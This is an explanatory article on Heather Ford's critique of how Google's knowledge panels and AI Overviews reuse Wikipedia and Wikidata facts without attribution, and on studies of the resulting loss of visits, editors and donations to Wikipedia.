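# Heather Ford on Google's Reuse of Wikipedia: Knowledge Panels, Attribution and Volunteer Editing

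## Heather Ford and how Wikipedia's facts reach Google

Heather Ford is a South African media scholar who studies how facts gain authority online, particularly what happens to Wikipedia's facts when companies reuse them. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco, hosts it. Google and the makers of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa copy facts from Wikipedia and present them as their own answers. A person who asks Google for the population of a city may read a figure from Wikipedia without opening the site. Ford has written about this practice since 2015. She criticizes the copies for leaving out information, above all where a fact came from.

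### An advocate of open content turns critic

Ford studied journalism at Rhodes University in South Africa and then worked for organisations that promote open content, works that anyone may copy and adapt. She describes herself as the first public lead of Creative Commons South Africa, the local arm of the organisation that writes the best-known free copyright licences. According to her profile at the University of Technology Sydney, from 2006 to 2008 she ran iCommons, an international nonprofit that Creative Commons had started. She also sat on the Wikimedia Foundation's advisory board.

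She looked back on those years in "Rise of the Underdog", her chapter in Reagle and Koerner's *Wikipedia @ 20* (2020), a collection of essays for the encyclopedia's twentieth anniversary. She thought South African copyright law served foreign publishers at the expense of local readers, and that free licences could offer a way round it. In 2005 the journal *Nature* compared 42 science articles and found an average of about four errors per Wikipedia entry and three per *Encyclopædia Britannica* entry. She celebrated that volunteers with hardly any money had nearly matched the professionals.

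In *Heather Ford on Why Critical Wikipedia Research Is More Important Than Ever* (2025), Ford writes that she stopped believing open licences were the key to liberation. From Johannesburg and Nairobi, she saw editors rejecting articles about subjects outside Europe and North America. The open-content movement's focus on the United States also upset her, as she told the podcast Reimagining the Internet in *Wikipedia, The Last Bastion of Truth Online with Heather Ford*, and in 2009 she went back to university for a master's degree at Berkeley. There she read a blog post about Makmende, a Kenyan superhero character. Kenyan contributors had tried to write an English Wikipedia article about him, but other editors had repeatedly deleted it, partly because they considered him not notable enough. The case led her to investigate how such barriers had developed in a project that anyone could edit.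 After Berkeley she worked as an ethnographer in Nairobi, then did a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute from 2012 to 2015. She taught at Leeds until the end of 2017 and, after some months at the University of New South Wales, moved to the University of Technology Sydney, where she is now a professor. She still studies what Wikipedia omits. Her current project, which the university describes in *Does Wikipedia know it all?* (2025), covers 35,000 articles about Australian places.

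Ford's criticism of Google grew out of the research for her book on the Wikipedia article about the 2011 Egyptian revolution. She followed editors as they argued for almost two weeks over whether to call the events "protests" or a "revolution". Anyone who opened such an article while the news was breaking would see a warning at the top that its contents were changing, but someone who got the same fact from Google or Siri would not. She told Reimagining the Internet that if she was "beating up on anyone" in the book, it was Google and the other platforms that take Wikipedia's claims without adequate credit or context. Ford, who once campaigned for free copying, still wants facts to circulate, but she objects to copies that hide the editors' disagreements.

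Her main texts on the subject, in order:

- *Semantic Cities*, with Mark Graham (2016): a book chapter, which Ford announced in 2015, on how Jerusalem appears in three language editions of Wikipedia, in public databases and on Google.
- *Provenance, power and place*, with Graham (2016): a journal article on what people can no longer do once facts lose their sources.
- "Rise of the Underdog" (2020): the chapter in *Wikipedia @ 20*, with a call for a public campaign to make platforms show where their facts come from.
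- *Writing the Revolution* (2022): the book on the Egyptian article, from MIT Press.
- Two papers with Andrew Iliadis, a media scholar at Temple University in Philadelphia (2023): one on Wikidata as an infrastructure for facts, one on the platforms that gather facts into a single place.
- Work on generative AI (from 2023): a talk entitled "Is the Web Eating Itself?" and a study of the risks to Wikimedia's projects, with Michael Davis and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, which the University of Technology Sydney lists as completed in October 2024.

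Graham, an internet geographer, supervised Ford's doctorate, and their joint work gives the clearest account of the machinery.

### From an article to an answer

The fact that Johannesburg is a city in South Africa, for example, appears in Wikipedia in the text of a long article or in the infobox, the table of key facts beside the opening paragraphs. A human reader can find it easily, but a computer program has more difficulty because the fact can be worded in many ways and the program can't reliably tell that they all mean the same thing.

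The remedy dates from 2001, when Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, published a plan with James Hendler and Ora Lassila for what they called the semantic web. Alongside pages for people, the web would carry short statements for machines. Each statement has a subject, a relation and an object, and engineers call it a triple. Ford and Graham use Johannesburg as their illustration:

Johannesburg – city in – South Africa

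The two names form a fact only when a label connects them. The label "city in" makes one fact, and "largest city in" makes another, so a limited number of objects can produce an enormous number of statements. Each part of the triple also has its own identifier, which lets a program distinguish this Johannesburg from anything else with that name. When the population grows, an editor needs to change only one value in the entry.

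Someone has to decide in advance which relations the database will hold and what each slot may contain. These decisions make up the data model. It may convert every distance to kilometres, accept population figures only from national statistical agencies, or restrict a country's languages to a fixed list. Many of these choices are routine, but a slot that takes only one value can't describe a dispute over a city's status the way a paragraph in an article can. Ford and Graham's interest in the technology starts from that difference.

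A knowledge graph is a database of triples that share objects. For example, Johannesburg links to South Africa, which links to its other cities and its presidents, and a program can follow the links from one to the next. Two such graphs matter to how Wikipedia's facts reach Google.

Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, began in 2012. Volunteers edit it, though automated programs added most of the early data by copying it from Wikipedia articles. Every item has a number, such as Q42 for the novelist Douglas Adams. The project was meant partly to serve Wikipedia, which then had more than 250 language editions. Each edition's editors had to update facts such as the population of Paris separately, and a central store would let one correction reach every edition. Wikidata was also meant to give outside services a convenient supply of structured facts, and Google helped pay for its development.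 Many of Wikidata's statements were added without a usable source, which is important to Ford's argument.

Google owns the Google Knowledge Graph, and outsiders cannot inspect it as they can Wikidata. It combines facts from Wikipedia, Wikidata and other sources in proportions that Google does not disclose. Ford and Graham report that the company refuses to answer questions about how it arrives at its results. Anyone tracing a fact into Google must therefore infer its route by comparing what Google shows with what the source shows. In August 2016, Ford and Graham looked up Oxford and found that Google gave an older population figure than the English Wikipedia article it linked to. They judged it most likely that Google had stored the number from an earlier version of the article. This inference is reasonable, since Google works from stored copies of web pages. If they are right, an editor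 who corrects Wikipedia cannot count on the correction appearing in Google soon afterwards.

In the last step, Google displays the facts. When someone searches for a person, place or thing, it shows a knowledge panel, a box of facts, beside or above the list of results. When someone asks a question, it may answer directly on the results page, so that the user does not have to click on anything. Ford's examples in Reagle and Koerner's collection are the president of Uganda and last year's winner of *MasterChef Australia*, answers that Google and Siri will probably both take from the English Wikipedia. Siri gives only one spoken sentence, with no page around it. In a review of Ford's book for *The Signpost*, a newsletter by and for Wikipedia's contributors, Kolbe (2022) remarked that assistants now read the encyclopedia's contents to millions of people as definitive answers, a success that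 few would have predicted.

Ford thinks the triple has changed Wikipedia's standing as well as its reach. She told Reimagining the Internet that a fact gains authority as it spreads. The finding that smoking causes cancer would have had no force if it had stayed in the laboratory. Wikipedia's facts spread easily because they come in small, regular pieces. Political operatives, marketers and public relations firms fight over Wikipedia's wording because whoever settles it there has a fair chance of settling it on Google, Apple and Amazon too.

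When Ford announced the Jerusalem study in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Semantic Cities*, she wrote that all major search engines were doing something similar and that she and Graham did not mean to single out Google or Wikidata. They wanted the people who build these systems to explain how they decide what to show.

### Google's announcement of 2012

Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in May 2012. Amit Singhal, the Google executive who wrote *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, explained that search had until then matched words. A search engine treated "taj mahal" as two words, though a user might want the monument, the musician or a casino in Atlantic City. The graph would let Google work with "things, not strings".

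Singhal named three public sources: Freebase, Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook. Freebase was an open database of facts from Metaweb, a company Google bought in 2010. It had 12 million items at the time, and Google spent the next two years expanding it with information from Wikipedia, the Factbook and other sources, according to MPR News' *Google strives to enlighten with new search tool* (2012). By the launch, the graph held more than 500 million objects and more than 3.5 billion facts about them and their relationships. Singhal did not list Wikidata, so Google was already extracting facts from Wikipedia before Wikidata could have supplied them. Wikidata later made this easier.

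The announcement gave the example of a search for Marie Curie, which would bring up her dates of birth and death, her education and her discoveries. Google chose the facts by studying what people had asked about each subject, so Charles Dickens's panel would favour his books and Frank Lloyd Wright's would favour his buildings. Singhal said that the information on Tom Cruise answered 37 percent of people's next queries about him. The first users were English speakers in the United States.

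### Two licences and a gap in copyright

Whether Google must credit Wikipedia depends on which material it uses. Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Anyone may copy and alter the text, even for profit, if they name the source and release any altered version on the same terms. Campaigners call the second condition copyleft, and Ford promoted it during her years as an activist.

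Wikidata uses a different licence, Creative Commons Zero (CC0), which waives every right the law allows a publisher to waive. A company may take the whole database and build a product on it without ever mentioning Wikidata. Google has a contract with Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that reuse Wikimedia's content. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman hosted a talk by Ford in 2023 and wrote an account of it. A reader pointed out in a comment there that Google's contract cannot include a licence fee for Wikidata, because CC0 already lets anyone use the data for free.

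Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but generally not bare facts, and this limit matters more than either licence. Google must credit Wikipedia if it copies the opening paragraph of the Johannesburg article into a panel, but it generally doesn't have to credit anyone if it stores only the fact that Johannesburg is a city in South Africa. This is true whether it found the fact in Wikidata or in the article.

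Some Wikipedians wanted Wikidata to adopt a licence that required attribution. *The Signpost* carried a demand for one in June 2016, on the ground that Google and others were profiting from volunteers' labour. Such a licence could have done little for single facts. It might have limited wholesale copying because, as Ford and Graham note, Wikidata could have claimed a database right, a separate protection that some countries give to the work of compiling a collection. Ford and Graham concede that there may be no legal barrier to the reuse, but argue that platforms have an ethical duty to keep facts connected to where they came from.

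### Ford's thesis

Ford argues that when Google or an assistant drops attribution, the naming and linking of a source, readers can no longer check a fact, see how settled it is or correct it. She considers this the most serious harm. She also argues that answers on Google's own pages keep people away from Wikipedia, which finds its volunteers and donors among its visitors. In "Rise of the Underdog" she called reuse without credit Wikipedia's "greatest existential threat to date".

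She wrote that two years before ChatGPT. The third part of the argument came later, in a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that Zuckerman (2023) reported in *Heather Ford*. She argued that chatbots extend a change that began when the Knowledge Graph let Google reply in its own voice, with one answer instead of a list of sources.

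## What readers lose when the source disappears

Wikipedians who complained about Google's panels struggled to explain what was wrong with them. Volunteers write Wikipedia to spread information, and Google was spreading it. If a panel shows the right population for a city, it is hard to say what the reader has lost. In *Provenance, power and place*, Ford and Graham attribute this difficulty to a habit of treating provenance, the record of where information came from, as just another piece of missing information. They ask instead what people can no longer do when it is missing.

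### Sen's capability approach

They borrow the question from Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher. His capability approach evaluates development programmes by what they enable people to do if they choose. In a standard example, someone who is fasting and someone who has no food eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Counting calories would miss that difference. Similarly, two people may read the same correct figure, one on Wikipedia and one on Google, but only the Wikipedia reader can find out where it came from and dispute it.

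Ford and Graham apply the idea to places. What outsiders read about a city affects how they see it and, in cases like Jerusalem, whose claims win international support. Ford and Graham therefore think people should be able to shape a city's online description, much as residents have long fought for rights over its public land.

Facts can be stored as triples without losing their sources. Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila's 2001 plan for the semantic web required programs to show their evidence. In their example, an online service finds someone's contact details and, to your surprise, places the person in Johannesburg. Your computer requests proof, and the service sends back its reasoning. Digital signatures would confirm that the information came from a trusted source. Google's panels kept the short statements but did not show users any proof for them.

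### Checking the population of Oxford

A reader who doubts the population that Wikipedia gives for Oxford can open the citation and compare the figure with its source. If she finds no citation, she can add a "citation needed" tag, which alerts readers and editors. She can also change the number herself, and if another editor objects, the two can discuss it on the article's public talk page. Ford and Graham concede that this takes skill, because newcomers must learn the editors' rules and jargon, and that some statements on Wikipedia have no citation.

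The Google panel that Ford and Graham examined gave Oxford's population without a source. Clicking on "population" brought up the same number in larger type, followed by a link to Wikipedia, which had a newer figure. A reader might guess, as Ford and Graham did, that Google had stored an old copy, but could not confirm it. Editing Wikipedia would not have corrected the panel, because Wikipedia already had the newer figure.

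That left the "feedback" link below the panel, where readers could describe the mistake but got no reply. Google explained on its help page that feedback helped it judge its search experiments, of which it ran tens of thousands in a typical year. Ford and Graham go too far when they conclude that users could not tell Google whether a fact was accurate, because their own screenshots include a "Wrong?" link above the city's name, and the help page was about search in general. But their evidence supports the narrower complaint that people who reported an error could not learn whether anyone had read the report or who would decide.

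In "Rise of the Underdog", Ford describes a worse case, in which Google listed the *New York Times* journalist Rachel Abrams as dead. Google advised her to send feedback every three or four days, using several internet addresses and different logins, and to get more people to do the same. Ford comments that this is no policy for correcting false information. Wikipedia can block the accounts of editors who pose as several people. In 2022 Kolbe still described Google as "famously unresponsive" to people who pointed out errors in its panels.

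### Disputed facts

Ford and Graham's argument has more force when a fact is disputed than when it is merely out of date, like an old population figure. For *Semantic Cities* they chose Jerusalem, which both Israelis and Palestinians claim as their capital. They compared the Arabic, Hebrew and English Wikipedias, with a translator's help for the first two, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Google's panel displayed "Capital of Israel" under the city's name, though at the time no government except Israel's recognised it as such; the United States did so in December 2017. The panel credited a United Nations database for the city's area and population, as Ford noted in her Oxford Internet Institute post, but she and Graham had to trace the source of the line about the capital themselves.

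Wikipedia's account of Jerusalem's status ran to almost 1,500 words in May 2016, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted by Hot Air as *You probably haven’t even noticed Google’s sketchy quest to control the world’s knowledge* (2016). None of that detail reached the panel. In Slate's *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?* (2015), Graham thought it unlikely that anyone at Google had meant to take sides. He blamed databases and algorithms, and gave other examples of disputes settled this way. In searches from London, Google corrected "Londonderry", the unionist name for the Northern Irish city, to the nationalist "Derry". It listed Northern Cyprus as a state, though only one other country recognised it, and Kosovo as a territory, though 112 did. International recognition can't explain both choices, and Google gave users no other rule.

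Graham argued that such places have "multiple truths" that are hard to fit into a single database entry. The format is only part of the problem, because Wikidata lets editors record conflicting statements about the same thing, including the claims of both Israelis and Palestinians. Google still chooses what appears under the city's name in a knowledge panel.

Wording on Wikipedia can become fixed even before Google copies it, as happened with the article on the Egyptian revolution. Experienced editors had resisted newcomers who wanted to change the title from "protests" to "revolution", because such an important change needed agreement on the talk page. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011. That day the number of people editing the article rose from 25 to 84, and one editor changed the title two hours after the resignation, long before the discussion had finished, as Ford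 recounts in The Conversation. Others kept changing the dates in the infobox from "25 January – ongoing" to "25 January – 11 February", which made the revolution look complete. Four hours after the title change, an editor who had worked on the Egyptian article renamed the Tunisian uprising article to match.

Search engines also favour the title and infobox. In her summary of *Writing the Revolution*, Ford writes that the wording and dates the crowd fought for are now the stable facts in panels and assistants' answers. Google also copied carelessly. For several years, its panel on the revolution included the words "Deaths section below" after the number of people killed, referring to a part of the Wikipedia article that the panel didn't contain. Noah Zweig reports in his review of the book that many participants in the uprising were still unhappy with parts of the article a decade later (Zweig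 (2023), in *Writing the Revolution*). Readers can find such disagreements on the article's talk page, but not in the panel, which shows a name, two dates and a death toll.

### One answer for everyone

When Ford announced the Jerusalem study, she also worried that Google's filters personalised each user's results, so nobody could see how their own differed from other people's. By 2023 she and Andrew Iliadis were arguing that scholars had paid too much attention to personalised content and too little to centralisation. They use the term "fast facts" for the facts that companies now gather from across the web and present as their own answers. Their examples include Google's panels for Philadelphia and Sydney, whose descriptions ended with the word "Google" and had no link to Wikipedia. They compare the missing source to the missing nutrition label on fast food.

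Graham's test in Slate already fitted the later view better, since he reported the same "capital of Israel" line for searches from Britain, the United States, Israel and the Palestinian Territories. A single answer lets everyone see and criticise the same text, but it also gives one company's choice far more influence. Ford writes that people generally take Google's version as more truthful than Wikipedia's, even when it isn't. She gives no data for that comparison, though she and Iliadis cite a 2020 survey in which 95 percent of respondents rated knowledge panels at least "trustworthy".

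### The right to verifiability

"Rise of the Underdog" turns the argument about abilities into one about rights. Verifiability is Wikipedia's rule that readers must be able to check a statement against a published source. Ford reads it as giving readers a right to check whether an article represents its source accurately. It also gives editors a duty, in her reading, to have a reliable source for everything they write and to cite it in the text wherever someone is likely to challenge the statement. When Google copies the statement without the link, it uses the editors' work but doesn't accept their duty to show readers the source.

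Ford relies on Dario Taraborelli, a former head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, who followed Google's knowledge panels from their early days. An early version had a prominent link to Wikipedia beside each fact under the opening paragraph, and even mentioned the licence. The links then shrank, lost their underlining and faded to a barely visible grey. By the time Ford wrote the chapter, facts below the opening paragraph tended to have no citation, and the links among them led to other Google pages. She doesn't date these changes, but Connor McMahon and colleagues found in 2017 that the panels almost never cited Wikipedia for those facts.

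Ford wants a public campaign to bring verifiability back. She lists four things that users must be able to understand:

- exactly where a fact comes from;
- how stable or unstable it is;
- how they could help to improve it;
- the rules by which someone decides what to show.

On a screen, a clear link to the right Wikipedia article would restore most of what readers lose, because the article has the warnings, the edit button and the talk page. But only Google can explain why it picked one fact over another. Voice assistants are a harder problem because a spoken answer can't include a clickable link.

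The list also shows why Ford considers the loss of verifiability more important than the loss of visitors. Technology companies could make up for missing donations, and campaigners had already asked them to give to the Wikimedia Foundation's annual appeal. Ford replies that money will not solve the problem. A company could donate generously and still show the population of Oxford without a source.

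### Wikidata's missing references

Ford makes some of the same criticisms of Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, which she writes in "Rise of the Underdog" "has done exactly the same thing" as Google. According to Ford and Graham, half of Wikidata's statements had no reference in 2016, and another 30 percent credited Wikipedia without naming an article. Ford does not count a credit to "Italian Wikipedia" as verifiable, because the reader would have to search an entire encyclopedia to check it.

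Many sources were lost when data was copied from Wikipedia into Wikidata. Denny Vrandečić, who led Wikidata, had written early on that it should not extract Wikipedia's data wholesale, because Wikipedia's licence did not permit it, but automated programs copied a great deal anyway. Citations in Wikipedia articles follow no uniform format, so the programs often recorded only which language edition a fact came from. Google cannot pass on a source that Wikidata never stored, but it had a part in the project, having paid a quarter of the initial funding, as Kolbe noted in 2016. By then, volunteers had begun to improve the sourcing through a project called WikiCite.

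*Writing the Revolution* shows what can go wrong even inside Wikimedia. A Wikipedia editor called SarahSV looked after the article on *Night*, Elie Wiesel's book about his time in concentration camps with his father. She had left the genre blank in the infobox because scholars disagree about it, and because Holocaust deniers call the book a novel to make it seem invented. A Wikidata program found the label "autobiographical novel" in the Italian Wikipedia, treated the English blank as missing data and filled it in. SarahSV could not work out how to remove the label, and it was hard to tell from the article's history when it had been added.

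She was an experienced editor, and she knew there was a dispute. Most people would have less chance of correcting Wikidata. Its discussions take place in English, whatever language a fact came from, and its data structures require technical knowledge that many Wikipedians lack. Ford and Graham still rate it well above Google, because anyone can at least inspect a Wikidata entry and question it.

### Objections to Ford's argument

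Wikipedia's contributors agreed to let anyone copy their work, but the licence asks for credit in return, and Ford is speaking mainly for readers, who never agreed to anything. Contributors' consent is a stronger objection to her argument in the case of Wikidata, whose founders chose to waive credit altogether. Ford responds by criticising that choice, which amounts to conceding that Google took what Wikidata offered.

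The law does not help Ford much, so she and Graham appeal to an ethical duty to name sources. Historians and journalists name theirs even for facts that anyone may legally repeat, because readers need some way to judge those facts. But Wikipedia cannot force Google to meet an ethical duty, which is presumably why Ford calls for a public campaign.

A more awkward objection is that many readers never open a citation. On Sen's approach, however, the ability to check a source can matter even to people who seldom use it. A few careful readers can also correct an article for everybody else. Google's defenders could reply that its users benefit from those corrections too, without checking anything. That holds only if the corrections reach Google promptly, and in the Oxford case the newer figure had not. But one city is weak evidence, and Ford and Graham did not measure how often panels fell behind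 or how many people would have followed a link to check.

Ford's own research suggests that a link to Wikipedia may lead readers from one doubtful statement to another, since a crowd can rename an article in two hours. In The Conversation, she calls Wikipedia's neutrality a "mirage". Kolbe lists vulnerability to emotional crowds among the main weaknesses that Ford's book identifies in Wikipedia. Ford's defence is that Wikipedia keeps a public record of editors' disputes, so a reader who follows the link can see that editors objected to "revolution" and what they said. But a link would not help with the African subjects that editors kept out of the encyclopedia.

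## Whether answers on Google cost Wikipedia visitors and editors

People who read Wikipedia's facts on Google don't see Wikipedia's edit button or its requests for donations. Ford considers this a threat to the encyclopedia, though a less important one than the loss of verifiability. She draws on former research head Dario Taraborelli, who described a "paradox of reuse" in 2015. He meant that services using facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata give people less reason to visit those sites.

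Fewer visits could do harm because Wikipedia relies on a feedback loop. Readers arrive, a few of them correct a mistake and go on to become regular editors, and their work improves what the next readers find. Other readers see a banner and donate. A former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, adds that volunteers keep going partly because they know people read their work. Taraborelli was among those who feared that the loop could become a "death spiral", according to McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*. It would go like this:

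- Google shows an answer, so fewer people visit Wikipedia.
- With fewer visitors, Wikipedia gains fewer editors and donors.
- With fewer editors and less money, its articles get worse.
- Google copies the worse articles, so its answers get worse too.

Google could start such a spiral because most of Wikipedia's readers come through it. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation puts the historical share at nearly 90 percent and says this traffic is now in "structural decline".

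### Hiding the panels

Ford's evidence that answers on Google reduce visits to Wikipedia comes from McMahon and colleagues. They wrote a Chrome extension that hid any panel or direct answer containing Wikipedia's material, along with facts that Google might have taken from Wikipedia without crediting it. The extension left the ordinary search results in place, including links to Wikipedia. They first tested it on 22 people at their university for two to three weeks, but the participants made too few relevant searches to show whether the answers reduced visits.

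For a second experiment, they recruited 224 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant used Google to answer seven questions, most set by the researchers. The extension hid Wikipedia's material from a random group and left it in place for the rest. The main comparison covers 438 searches about travel, current events, films and celebrities. For each, Google returned both a link to Wikipedia and a panel or answer with Wikipedia's material.

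Participants went on to Wikipedia after 11.1 percent of searches when they could see the panels and answers, and after 20.5 percent when the extension hid them. The panels and answers therefore reduced visits to Wikipedia by 46 percent, a difference too large to put down to chance. One participant in the earlier experiment said in an interview that they usually clicked on Wikipedia only when no panel appeared.

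McMahon and colleagues also asked participants where they had found their information. When the panels and answers were visible, 52 percent named Google and 22 percent named Wikipedia. When they were hidden, 9 percent named Google and 34 percent named Wikipedia. The researchers treat this as a sign that people credit the wrong source. But someone who read a fact in a panel did find it on Google, so the replies don't prove that participants thought Google had written it.

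Missing citations only partly explain this. The individual facts in knowledge panels almost never had a citation, but only 7 percent of the direct answers that the university participants saw lacked one, and a quarter cited Wikipedia. McMahon and colleagues could not tell whether people overlooked Wikipedia because its name was missing or because it was in small type.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, though more than half of Google's American searches already came from mobile devices. People paid to answer set questions may also click more or less than people pursuing their own interests. The 46 percent figure applies only to searches that returned both a Wikipedia link and a panel or answer drawn from Wikipedia, so it doesn't measure Wikipedia's total loss of visitors.

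Wikimedia's own figures from 2015 showed Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic rising slightly, but this doesn't rule out a loss of visitors. Google's share can rise while visits from Google fall, if visits from other sources fall faster. Google might also have sent more people to Wikipedia because people were searching more, even as its panels kept some away. The experiment avoids both problems by comparing similar searches with and without the panels.

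### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to everyone in the United States. They appear above the search results and can answer questions that no panel covers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured their effect on Wikipedia by comparing about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. It compared these editions because about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries where Google did not introduce Overviews by default until 2025.

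Before May 2024, English articles in the German comparison received an average of 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December they received 3,559, or 15.7 percent fewer. But visits to the German articles also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8 percent, without Overviews. Most of the English decline therefore had some other cause, perhaps the time of year. The English articles lost 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

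An earlier version of the paper estimated a loss of about 15 percent. The October 2026 version still reports 16.5 percent in a comparison with Japanese articles, but gives that figure less weight because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different readership and Google introduced Overviews in Japan only three months after the American launch. The size of the estimate depends on the comparison language. The estimate also assumes that English and European traffic would have moved in parallel without Overviews, and it would not hold if the two had diverged widely. Because it averages in many searches that never showed an Overview, the effect was probably larger where one appeared.

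*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment like McMahon's that comes closer to measuring that effect. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on desktop computers and tracked their ordinary searches for two weeks. For a random group of 374, an extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Almost nobody worked out what had changed. Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it.

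That is a fall of 38 percent, which the June 2026 revision raised to 39.8 percent, as PPC Land reported. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, and the first result lost the most clicks. This is bad news for Wikipedia, which often ranks near the top, but Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to all websites and did not report Wikipedia's separately.

Google argues that Overviews send people to useful pages and may lead them to search more. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also disputes the use of referrals as a measure. The experiment gives Google little support. Participants with Overviews searched no more often than the others, and Agarwal and Sen later wrote that those who did click through spent no more time on websites. Links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8 percent of clicks.

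### What the percentages count

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that human page views had fallen by 8 percent. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* gives the period as March to August 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. This figure is easy to confuse with the results of the experiments, which measure something else.

| Source | What it counts | Compared with | Difference |
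|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon and colleagues | Visits to Wikipedia after searches that returned a panel or answer with its material | Similar searches with that material hidden | −46% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks to all websites after searches that triggered an AI Overview | Similar searches with the Overview hidden | −38% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | All visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles | The same articles in German and French | −5.45% and −4.82% |
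| Wikimedia Foundation, in Computing | Human page views from every source | The same months a year earlier | −8% |

The two largest figures cover only searches where Google displayed the feature. In Agarwal and Sen's data, the loss falls from 38 percent on those searches to about 19 percent over all searches, where participants in the ordinary group made 0.52 clicks per search, against 0.64 in the group without Overviews. It would be smaller still in a count that included other search engines and countries without Overviews, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's does. Overviews have become more common since 2024, so their estimate may be too low for today.

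The Foundation's figure of an 8 percent decline has no comparison group. It includes readers who moved to chatbots or social media and readers who lost interest. It also depends on separating people from automated programs, which account for 35 percent of page views according to Wikimedia Foundation slides. Some of these programs pass for human readers, and a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots.

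Comparisons over longer periods are also hard to interpret. Henner reports that page views across Wikimedia's projects fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, or 9 percent, while the number of internet users rose by 83 percent. He also cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that Wikipedia's monthly visits fell by 23 percent between 2022 and 2025. He doubts that AI is the main cause, and thinks that younger people scroll through short content instead of searching for articles. The Foundation expects further losses from search. According to a guide to its plans in *The Signpost*, it aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December 2026.

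### From visitors to editors and donors

Experiments have shown that answers on Google reduce clicks, but it is still an inference that Wikipedia loses editors as a result. Very few readers edit in any case. The Wikimedia Foundation counts about 1.5 billion readers a month, based on devices rather than people, and 273,000 editors, or roughly one editor for every 5,500 readers.

Applying that rate to the lost visits would be a mistake, because Google's answers mostly keep away people who wanted a single fact, and they were probably less likely than other readers to start editing. But someone looking up a population figure is well placed to notice that it is out of date, and correcting a number is an easy first edit. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without following readers from arrival to first edit.

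In its March 2026 bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation wrote that the drop in readers was already affecting new accounts and contributions. In the same issue, it announced an experiment to measure how many readers create an account and whether the rate depends on how they reached the site. The Foundation had asserted the connection before it had this measurement. It was more cautious in 2025, when it warned that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

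Henner reports that new account registrations fell 36 percent, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Google's answers are a poor explanation for most of this drop. Page views fell by only 9 percent over the same years, so most of the drop must come from a smaller share of visits leading to a new account. One possible reason is that mobile phones rose from 62 to 74 percent of traffic, and editing is harder on a small screen. The timing doesn't fit well either, since Henner reports that registrations grew by about 10 percent a year from 2008 to 2015, which includes the first three years of the Knowledge Graph.

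*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared page views, visitors, edits and editors before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using data from twelve languages between January 2021 and January 2024. Most speakers of six of these languages, including Russian and Farsi, lived where ChatGPT was unavailable, at least until late 2023. None of the four measures fell after the launch. Page views and visitors rose, but they rose less in the languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT.

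These data end before AI Overviews arrived, so they can't rule out a later decline. Simperl warned in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) that "we're not out of the woods yet".

A total for a whole language can also hide losses on particular subjects. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for such losses in 2,206 popular English articles created since 2020. They had the model behind ChatGPT write an article under each title and measured how closely it resembled Wikipedia's. If people were replacing Wikipedia with ChatGPT, the articles the model imitated most closely should have lost the most readers.

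After ChatGPT launched, the articles it imitated well received about 29,000 fewer views a month in their first six months, relative to the other articles, than before the launch. This was mainly because views of the other articles rose. The same comparison showed about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. Lyu and colleagues suggest that editors may react more slowly than readers.

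The best evidence that a smaller audience discourages editors is older and comes from the Chinese government's 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still edit, but Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that they reduced their contributions by about 43 percent on average, and that those who cared most about the social side of editing cut back most. This supports Henner's point about motivation, but the block suddenly removed fellow editors as well as readers. A gradual loss of people looking up facts may have a much weaker effect.

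Donations are easier to connect to visits, because people must see a banner to respond to it. McMahon and colleagues cite a Foundation report from 2014–15 showing that banners brought in almost 60 percent of the Foundation's revenue. About 7.7 million people donated in 2023–24, or one for every 200 readers. None of these studies measured whether answers on Google reduced donations. The most loyal donors may also be frequent visitors who would keep coming even if Google answered their questions.

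### Worse articles and worse answers

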